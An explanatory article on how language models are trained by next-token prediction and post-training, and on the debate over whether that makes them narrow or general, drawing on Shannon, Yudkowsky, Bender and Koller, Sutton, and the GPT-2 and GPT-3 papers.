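# Next-token prediction and human feedback as training objectives: are language models trained for a narrow task or a general one?

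## How language models are trained, and what "narrow" and "general" can mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. After the words "The capital of France is", a good one gives a high probability to "Paris" and a very low one to "cheese". The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. The later stages, called post-training, turn this predictor into a system that answers questions and follows instructions.

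People who agree on how this procedure works still disagree about what it trains a model to do. Some call the task narrow because its only product is plausible text. Others argue that programming, translation and chess can all be written as text, so a system that predicts text well enough must get good at those too. They disagree partly about facts and partly about the words "narrow" and "general", which people apply to several different things.

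### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space, as Sebastian Raschka explains in his account of next-token prediction. The model works on the tokens' identification numbers, not their letters. At each position in a text, it produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

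In next-token prediction, the correct answers are already in the text. A chunk of five tokens gives four training examples, in which the model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on to the fifth. Nobody has to label anything, which is why researchers call the method self-supervised and developers can use as much text as they can collect.

Guessing one token at a time may look like a poor substitute for modelling whole texts. Mathematically it loses nothing. The probability of any sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ factors exactly into next-token probabilities:

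P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether the tokens form a sonnet, a Python program or the moves of a chess game. A model that assigns a probability to each next token therefore also assigns one to every complete text. The factoring is exact, so any error comes from the model's estimates.

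Training needs a measure of how good the estimates are, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one it gave 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one it was certain of costs nothing. Suppose that "Paris is in France." makes five tokens, with the full stop as the last, and that a model starts from "Paris":

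| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Paris is | in | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Paris is in | France | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Paris is in France | . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The four losses add up to 7 bits, so the average loss is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token. The four probabilities multiply to 1/128, or 2⁻⁷, so the total loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the whole continuation. Most software uses natural logarithms, which change only the unit. In Raschka's example, the loss is about 0.693 (1 bit) when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and rises to about 4.605 (6.6 bits) when the probability is 0.01.

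After the program computes the loss, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower it. If the model later gives "France" a probability of 1/2, the total loss falls from 7 bits to 6. The reduction is the same whether the network has stored this sentence or encodes which cities are in which countries, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The loss also has no term for truth, so if the training text had read "Paris is in Spain.", training would have raised the probability of "Spain" instead. Raschka notes more generally that next-token prediction provides no direct labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or following instructions.

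A model trained to predict the next token can generate text without separate training in writing. A program runs the model on the text so far, samples a token according to the model's probabilities (or takes the most likely one), adds it to the end, and repeats. With the probabilities above, sampling continues "Paris is" with "in" one time in eight. In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, an arrangement known as teacher forcing, whereas in generation it has to continue from its own earlier output.

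Such a loop produces better text when the model predicts better. If the model samples each letter based only on the previous two, the result is strings such as "THATTED OF TO", which look like English but mean nothing.

### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

Next-symbol prediction began as a way of measuring language, with a person making the predictions. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and gave the right letter after every miss. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69%. The misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average information in each letter and also the lowest average loss that an ideal predictor could reach. For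 a guesser who knows only that there are 27 possible symbols, the 26 letters and the space, the loss is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits a letter. Tables of three-letter frequencies reduce it to about 3.1. From the guesses of a subject who could see the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits a letter. The exact bounds are open to doubt, because Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, objected that bounds from guess counts do not in general converge on the right value, and had their subjects bet on the next symbol instead. But the entropy is above zero on anyone's estimate, because writers have choices, so no amount of training will reduce a model's loss on new text to zero.

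ML Frontiers' *The Objective Wars*, a history of training objectives, credits Yoshua Bengio's 2003 model as the first neural network trained on next-word prediction to beat the older n-gram models, which work from counts of short word sequences. Training it took three weeks on 40 processors. In 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, which was pretrained on next-token prediction and then adjusted separately for each task. Within months, Google's BERT overtook it on the standard tests of the time. BERT was trained to restore words hidden in the middle of a text, using the words on both sides, and for a while that looked like the better objective. OpenAI kept next-token prediction and enlarged the model and the data, through GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and those models could attempt new tasks from a prompt alone. Next-token prediction has been the default for text generation since then, but some developers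 train a model to predict several tokens ahead at once, and diffusion language models fill in many masked positions in parallel. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their pretraining methods, as ML Frontiers notes, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the leading models follow plain next-token prediction.

### What happens after pretraining

A base model is a model that has only had pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the drawback: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." If a user asks a question, the model may well add three more, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) addresses this by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare the model's answers. Developers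 use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, often abbreviated RLVR, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* gives the order as pretraining, demonstrations, preferences and then reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes a further stage that some developers have added between pretraining and the rest.

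These stages differ in whether a true next token exists. In pretraining, it is the next token in the text. In instruction tuning, it is the next token in the demonstration, and the loss is the same cross-entropy, although developers may leave the user's part of the text out of the average. It is accurate to say that a model "just predicts the next word" in both pretraining and instruction tuning.

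This description doesn't fit RLHF, where the model writes its own answer and the reward model scores it as a whole, with no reference text to match. RLVR often does have a right answer, but many different sequences of tokens can lead to it, and a program that passes the tests earns the reward whether or not anyone has written one like it. Direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that needs less compute, falls in between. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or new answers from the model during training. Both answers are supplied as text, but the model isn't meant to imitate the rejected one. With all of these methods, the network still outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the generation loop still samples from these probabilities. A chat model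 is therefore still a next-token predictor in the form of its output, even though its developers have stopped optimising it for prediction.

### Senses of "narrow" and "general"

The word "narrow" tends to blur several distinctions, including that last one. It can refer to the form of the output. A language model outputs only tokens, which makes it as limited in form as a telegraph. This barely restricts what it can express, because a small set of symbols can carry almost anything, and the 27 that Shannon used (26 letters and a space) are enough to write a novel.

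It can refer to the criterion, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Pretraining has only one, the cross-entropy loss, and people who call the training narrow usually have this in mind. That inference may not be sound, since in the worked example the same formula scores the guess at "is", which calls for some grammar, and the guess at "France", which calls for some geography.

The range of the training data can vary while the training objective stays the same. A developer can minimise the same loss over chess game records alone or over a large sample of the public web, but nobody would expect the two models to be able to do the same things.

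The mechanism is the computation that the trained weights carry out. It might be a store of memorised phrases, a set of shallow statistical habits, a general procedure for adding numbers, or a patchwork of all of these. The loss formula does not determine which, as the two routes to a better guess at "France" show, and good test results are not enough to identify it. Researchers have to look inside the network or devise tests on which the candidate mechanisms would give different results. People who say "It is only trained to predict the next word, so it is only autocomplete" are inferring a claim about the mechanism from a fact about the training criterion, and they need an argument for that inference.

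Finally, "narrow" and "general" can describe the range of tasks a system does competently. Two people can both be right if one calls a language model narrow because it was pretrained on one criterion and the other calls it general because it translates and writes programs. Any real disagreement between them is about whether applying one criterion to broad data tends to produce broad mechanisms and broad competence.

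European law judges generality by the range of tasks a model can do. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task competently, and can be integrated into a variety of further systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It includes models trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data but does not require that training. Nor does it require any particular internal mechanism, so a model that managed a wide range of tasks purely by memorisation would qualify.

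"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines treat code as text. The Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, and the guidelines are not binding. They single out language because a model can use it to reason, communicate and store knowledge, and because no other kind of output brings so many capabilities.

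One of the Commission's examples shows that a model can be general in some senses and narrow in another. The example is a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. It generates text, which can be any sentence a person might say aloud, on any subject, and a developer can train it with the same next-token loss as a chatbot. Its output is therefore as general in form as a chatbot's, and its data may be nearly as general. But the Commission does not regard it as a general-purpose model if transcription is the only task it can do competently.

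## The arguments over whether predicting text is a narrow task

Both sides accept that pretraining minimises a single number. Those who expect the result to be general usually argue that a very good predictor of text would have to know a great deal. Others expect it to be narrow because text leaves things out, such as the objects that words refer to and the results of acting on those objects.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

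Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. A popular argument says that training on human text cannot take a model past human level, because the model learns to imitate that text and an imitator needs no ability that the people it imitates lack. Yudkowsky disputes the last premise. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put down 8,633 first. A model that predicts the page from left to right has only 8,633 to go on, so it has to factor that number to give "89" a high probability. Multiplying two very large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to factor their product on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

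He finds the same asymmetry in ordinary prose. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers learned by running an experiment, and a predictor has to anticipate it without running anything. An essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict in a fixed number of computing steps per token. People make mistakes without effort, but foreseeing which mistake a particular writer will make takes knowledge of that writer. The argument comes to this:

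1. Pretraining lowers the loss whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.
2. Some tokens in human text come from processes that are easier to carry out than to predict.
3. A model can therefore go on lowering its loss by gaining abilities that no human writer has.

Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and infers that models probably don't think the way people do.

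A long comment accepts the numbered argument but rejects the bolder conclusion. It points out that, according to one influential theory, human brains also learn by predicting, in their case sensory input. Perfectly predicting everything a person will see would require predicting the results of experiments too, so neither task is clearly harder if the standard is perfection. With a lower standard, which task is harder depends on where the standard is set. Predicting sensory input well enough to live a normal life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. But people could not predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task. The commenter adds that we can infer little about what a particular system will do from what its loss function favours in the limit.

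Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the ceiling argument, and the two sides hardly disagree on that narrower claim. A later reviewer complained that the title still claims more than the essay establishes. The complaint is fair, because the title denies that the trained models are imitators, but the essay establishes only that their training task is prediction. A model trained to predict could still end up working much like an imitator if that were the most efficient way to predict most text.

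### How little the hardest tokens weigh

The numbered argument describes a way the loss could fall, but not how far training will go in that direction. Suppose that one token in ten million calls for factoring a large number, and that a model unable to factor has a loss 30 bits higher on that token. It then gives the right token about a billionth of the probability that a factoring model would. Yet its average loss is only 30 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.000003, bits per token higher. By comparison, figures in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) put an open model with 6 billion weights about 0.4 bits per token ahead of one with 1.3 billion on a large mixed collection of text. That gap is more than 100,000 times what factoring would save.

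Tokens with so little weight have almost no influence on training. There is also no easy path to the skill. A model might learn that a large prime always ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which saves about 1.3 bits on the last digit, but this doesn't bring it much closer to factoring a 200-digit number. If the same list of products appears many times in the training text, memorising it is easier than learning to factor.

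The same arithmetic gives some support to the other side when we count many skills. If 100,000 different skills each matter at one token in ten million, together they affect 1% of all tokens. If lacking the relevant skill again adds 30 bits at each of those tokens, learning them all would save an average of 0.3 bits per token, which is close to the whole gap between the two open models. Rare skills can therefore be worth learning when there are many of them. Which ones a model learns depends on how often they matter, how many bits they save, how easily training can find them and how much capacity the network has. We can't infer much about any of these factors from the fact that a perfect predictor would need a skill.

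Some of the loss would also remain however capable the predictor was, and Shannon's entropy measures this part. Yudkowsky imagines a person who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo", and a mind that knows the speaker well enough to give that word a 20% probability. But if the choice depended on something that left no trace in the preceding text, a more intelligent predictor would do no better.

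### People against small models

The ceiling argument assumes that people are good at the task models train on. Shlegeris and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. Sixty players worked through random passages of web text, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right one, much as Shannon's subjects had done with letters. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, scored higher than every player. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, all ended between 26% and 32%. An earlier study they cite, by other researchers, found a similar pattern on a podcast transcript, with 28% for fifty people's combined guesses and 36% for GPT-2.

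A language model's training loss depends on the probability it gives to the actual next token, not just on whether its top guess is right. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers devised a second game. Fifty-four players read a passage with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that GPT-2 had generated, and stated how likely each was to be real. The ratios between these judgments are enough to recover a probability. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a player who thinks each of the other two is half as likely as the real one gives the real one a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ½) = ½. For the full vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from a small sample of tokens to which GPT-2 gave high probability. People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2.

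This second result is the weaker one. It rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to follow, and people who misjudge their own confidence lose many bits even if they know the language well. The first game has a weakness too, because players had to guess GPT-2's tokens, which are often pieces of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing word pieces and how much from removing rare names, which models have learned and people haven't.

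Even so, the experiments count against the ceiling argument, since small models had already passed people on the criterion that training uses. They also count against treating better prediction as a sign of greater general ability, because the players could write more coherently than GPT-2 even though it predicted better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all of them, including details of spelling, formatting and naming that readers would not care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict better than people and still plan poorly, and that its advantage may come from holding more general knowledge than they do. Yann LeCun makes a separate objection about generation, that errors accumulate as a model continues its own output.

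### From the text to what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more positive case for prediction. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. A till receipt is a simple illustration. It lists items at 2.40 and 3.15, and then a total of 5.55. A model that treats the three digits of the total as random loses about 10 bits on them, while one that adds the prices loses almost none. The till produced the total by adding, and a model can predict it best by doing the same. (OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 argued along similar lines that ordinary text contains examples of many tasks.)

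The receipt also shows the limits of the claim. Nothing on it depends on the till's wiring, so training on receipts would not teach a model about the wiring. A model might also do fairly well by memorising common combinations of prices. How much of the underlying process a model captures, and in what form, is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by looking for board positions inside networks trained on game records. Sutskever has since become more cautious about the results. Melanie Mitchell quotes his later remark that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review.

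People often support Sutskever's view with the mathematical result that predicting text well and compressing it well are the same problem. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the link through arithmetic coding, a method that turns any predictor into a file compressor. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part again for the following token, and so on. For "Paris is in France.", where the model gave the four tokens after "Paris" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the interval shrinks to widths of 1/2, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/128.

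Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole continuation, because a receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and read off the tokens. Specifying an interval of width 1/128 takes about 7 binary digits, which matches the total loss of 7 bits on that sentence. Rounding adds less than 2 bits to a text of any length. Lowering the cross-entropy loss and shortening the compressed file are therefore the same objective.

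Delétang and colleagues then used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, split into 2,048-byte pieces. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
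| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed images and speech better than the specialised formats. The paper's abstract gives it even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4% of the original size. Chinchilla used in-context learning to pick up the regularities of each piece, with no change to its weights. The small network had the same kind of objective but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. The two models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate those causes, but it does show that the objective alone doesn't determine how general a model will be.

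The compression argument is weakened by the table's omission of the model's size. A receiver needs a copy of the model to unpack the file, and when Delétang and colleagues count Chinchilla's weights, the "compressed" data come to about 14,000% of the original size. If the weights aren't counted, a model could compress a book to almost nothing by having memorised it. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the image and audio results, but the example shows that a small file is not in itself evidence of understanding. The equivalence between prediction and compression also means that a compressor can be used as a predictor. The researchers used gzip this way, giving a continuation more probability the fewer bits it added, but nobody considers gzip generally intelligent.

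What the equivalence does supply is an ideal. The Solomonoff predictor, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2⁻ˡ. If a program q gives a text x the probability q(x), the mixture S gives it at least that program's share:

S(x) ≥ 2⁻ˡ × q(x), and so −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ

So over a text of any length, the ideal predictor's total loss is at most ℓ bits more than the program's. If a short program can exploit a regularity in the text, the ideal predictor will exploit it too. But no computer can calculate this mixture exactly. Training adjusts a network of fixed size by small steps on a limited amount of text, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will find the same regularities. The compression argument and the prime-number argument both have this gap between the ideal predictor and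 the trained one.

### What "just a predictor" leaves out

Critics who call language models narrow often start from how the models generate text. In The Atlantic's *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, Tyler Austin Harper (2025) describes them as making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". He contrasts this with thinking and concludes that the models do not and cannot understand anything. His description is accurate for a base model's output, but his conclusion also depends on the disputed premise that a system cannot be thinking when it makes such guesses.

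The best-known label for Harper's view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". "Stochastic" refers to chance in the output, and "parrot" to repeating language without knowing what it means. *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that the label still fits. It says that a model learns by guessing the next word and adjusting, that it answers users by guessing again, and that no objective standard determines what should come next. The essay grants that the models are useful to millions of people and that newer training methods have improved them, but maintains that the basic process still turns language into language. In its simplified account of training, the model records each guess in a "statistical word ledger". This makes the parrot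 comparison look more natural than it is, because a network contains weights rather than a ledger, and the two sides disagree about what those weights compute.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues that critics of this kind confuse a system with the process that shaped it. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds a closer parallel from predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. A child may learn to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child is still doing addition. By the same reasoning, training a network to predict the next token can produce internal steps that look nothing like consulting word frequencies.

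His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the model Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. A line break is a token, so this is plainly next-token prediction. The network represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a winding curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the available width through what amounts to a rotation. It has learned to count and compare, which a table of words that tend to come before line breaks could not do.

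This is a good answer to Harper's inference, but it does not establish that models think or understand. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that even if "it's only a predictor" doesn't show that models lack intelligence, they might lack it for some other reason. We also can't tell from one example about line breaks how much of a model's behaviour has a more interesting explanation than memorised phrases. Another reader objected that prediction leaves out motive, because people also decide what they want to say and evaluate it before they say it. The comparison with the brain is weaker than the logical point, since predictive coding is a theory and Alexander himself calls it a close but inexact analogue.

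### Words without the world

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning, however much text it has. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate, and understanding as recovering that intention from the form. A system trained only to predict strings has access to form alone. Their argument does not depend on how the network works inside.

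They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns from the patterns how one of them, B, usually replies. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" In a second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and must then execute a program.

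The octopus argument combines two claims. The first, that the octopus lacks a connection between words and things, follows fairly directly from the definition of meaning. The second, that it will therefore fail at practical tasks, is a prediction about behaviour. An octopus that had read thousands of pages about bears, sticks and self-defence might send A good advice without ever having seen a bear. Bender and Koller reply that people constantly want to say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. That follows only if the octopus can do nothing but memorise, and whether trained networks can do more again depends on their mechanism.

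Bender and Koller make concessions that bear on whether predicting text is a narrow task. They accept that real Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret the tests could learn some of the code's meaning. They also consider translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If it doesn't, a system can lack meaning in their sense and still translate well, and their argument places no obvious limit on the range of tasks the system can do. They also say that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on more than form, which excludes many of today's chat models.

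Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a different reason for thinking that language models are the wrong foundation for intelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that a model of the world should predict what will happen, whereas language models "predict what a person would say". He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and thinks an intelligent system learns by acting, observing the consequences and adjusting. A language model learns from records of what people did, and Sutton argues that it has no goal in the world and no standard for what is right to say.

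Patel objected that next-token prediction is a prediction followed by an update when the result is surprising. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds. Patel's description fits pretraining, where the text supplies the right answer and the weights change when the model gets it wrong. During a conversation, a surprising reply from the user leaves the weights unchanged, as Sutton says. Patel pointed out that a model can still change its approach within a conversation, for example when it abandons a failed method partway through a math problem.

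Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens is also less sharp than he suggests. Laboratory notebooks, accident reports and match results record events, so predicting such a text partly means predicting the events. The model learns about them only as accurately as people wrote them down. It also never chooses its own experiments, and this is where Alexander's comparison with the brain is weakest, because much of what people sense results from their own movements. Patel's best counterexample was reinforcement learning on mathematics, where models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a model can have a goal there, finding the proof, but replied that mathematics is closer to planning and that knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience.

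### Whether a chat model is still a predictor

Kelsey Piper, in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), rejects Harper's description of current systems, arguing that a model is no longer simply a next-token predictor after post-training. To illustrate, she gave the base version of GPT-2 the words "who was the president in 1880", and it continued with an invented story about a president who resigned and was later elected to Congress. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue. A current chat model attempted the poem and named Rutherford B. Hayes.

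Piper also claims that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we observe comes from post-training, but her examples can't support that. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, as she acknowledges, so it differs from a 2026 chat model in size and training data as well as in post-training. Its answer also got history wrong, which instruction tuning alone might not have fixed. A fair comparison would test the same base model before and after post-training.

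She also asks how a system that only produces likely text could write something deliberately unlikely when a user requests it. A predictor could do this too, because after a request for a surprising sentence, a surprising sentence is likely to come next.

A critical reader replied beneath the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that fine-tuning shifts their probabilities but almost all the information is already in the base model. Piper also says "almost all", but is referring to behaviour rather than stored information. A base model could contain the fact that Hayes was president in 1880 and still fail to produce it when asked. Post-training could then change the model's behaviour a great deal while adding very little information.

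The critic offers no measurement either. The claim is weakest for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which can make a model more likely to produce solutions that appear in no text. If the base model would have found these solutions within a few hundred attempts, post-training has mostly made an existing ability reliable, but if it would never have found them, the ability did not come from predicting human text.

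## GPT-2 and GPT-3: translation, arithmetic and other tasks learned from text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no post-training, so whatever they could do came from predicting text. This makes them a clearer test than any current chat model of whether next-token prediction trains a model for a narrow task. OpenAI built both on the idea that one network can learn many tasks if people describe each task in words. Researchers at Salesforce had already tried this with labelled examples.

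### Ten tasks in one format

In 2018 most language systems performed a single task. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) combined ten tasks, including translation, summarisation, judging whether a film review is favourable and turning questions into database queries, by rewriting every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is a request to translate from English to German, the context is an English sentence and the answer is the German one. A single network with no task-specific components learned from about 1.9 million of these examples. It was trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, computed only over the answer tokens.

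The joint network did nearly as well overall as ten separate copies trained on one task each, with a total score of 572 against 586. The differences on some individual tasks were large. Translation fell from 25.5 to 13.7 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, while the score for extracting kinds of fact that were absent from training rose from 15.6 to 34.7. The network could also answer when the researchers asked whether a review was "happy" or "angry" instead of "positive" or "negative", largely by copying one of the two words from the question.

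People still had to collect and label a dataset for every task, which limited how many tasks the method could be used for. OpenAI's next step was to do without the labels.

### GPT-2's argument that text already contains tasks

A system trained for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, point out that a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph might need a translation, a summary or an answer to a question about it. The task can itself be written as text, so a translation example becomes one sequence with the words "translate to french", then the English, then the French.

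Ordinary next-token prediction already trains a model to predict such a sequence. Supervised training would count the loss only on the French tokens, while next-token prediction counts it on every token, including the French ones. A predictor that gives the true probabilities everywhere minimizes both losses, so nobody needs to mark which part is the answer. This is another argument about an ideal predictor, and Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is getting close to that ideal in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

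The argument also depends on text in which people state tasks and carry them out. To look for such text, OpenAI collected the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had shared and others had upvoted. After cleaning, this left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Some of them happen to contain translations. In one, a man says he hates the word "perfume" but likes the French "parfum" a little better. Another quotes a politician in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English. A model that can work out some of the French will predict the words after "which translates as" better than one that can't.

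OpenAI had tried to filter non-English pages out of GPT-2's training text, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text. This was one part in 4,000, and about 500 times less French than earlier researchers had used to train translation systems without translated pairs. The detector may have missed French phrases inside English pages, where the accidental translations are. To test translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a few lines, each with an English sentence, an equals sign and its French translation, followed by a new English sentence and another equals sign.

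GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating English into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that replaced one word at a time using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several systems trained without translated pairs but fell far short of the best of them, which scored 33.5. The translations were useless, but it was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because its developers had tried to remove French from the training data and almost none was left.

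Summarisation gave a similar result. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, GPT-2 wrote something that looked like a summary. Its average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 without those characters, which shows that the wording of the prompt did lead the model to attempt the task. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so GPT-2 had learned what a summary looks like better than it had learned to summarise.

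### GPT-3 and in-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the objective and made the model more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion weights. They tested GPT-3 entirely through its prompt. In-context learning is their name for this: the prompt contains an instruction, some worked examples or both, and the model continues it with no change to its weights. One of their tasks was to restore a word whose letters someone had cycled round. A prompt in that format, with the first line from the paper, looks like this:

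```
lyinevitab = inevitably
dengar = garden
ketbas =
```

The most likely continuation is "basket", if the model has inferred the rule. GPT-3 got under 4% of such words right with no examples, 22% with one and about 38% with a hundred. Its text came in tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, so it also had to have learned how the tokens were spelled. It almost never restored a word written backwards, even with a hundred examples.

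Brown and colleagues think that GPT-3 learned to solve the letter puzzles from the examples in the prompt, because such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in web text, though they couldn't confirm this. On other tests, the examples clarified the task rather than teaching the skill. In one, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without examples it scored 76%, partly because nothing in the prompt showed that the passage had to end there, so it gave some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised the score to 86%.

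Translation shows the difference most clearly. GPT-3's training text was 7% non-English by word count, so it had seen far more French than GPT-2.

| Model and prompt | English to French (BLEU) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a few example pairs | 5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, one example pair | 28.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-3, 64 example pairs | 32.6 | 39.2 |

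Adding a single example translation to the prompt raised GPT-3's French-to-English score by more than 12 BLEU points. One example is too little to teach a model French, so GPT-3 must have learned it during training. Brown and colleagues accept this for translation, but leave open how much GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt and how much it recognises tasks from its training. The answer probably differs from task to task.

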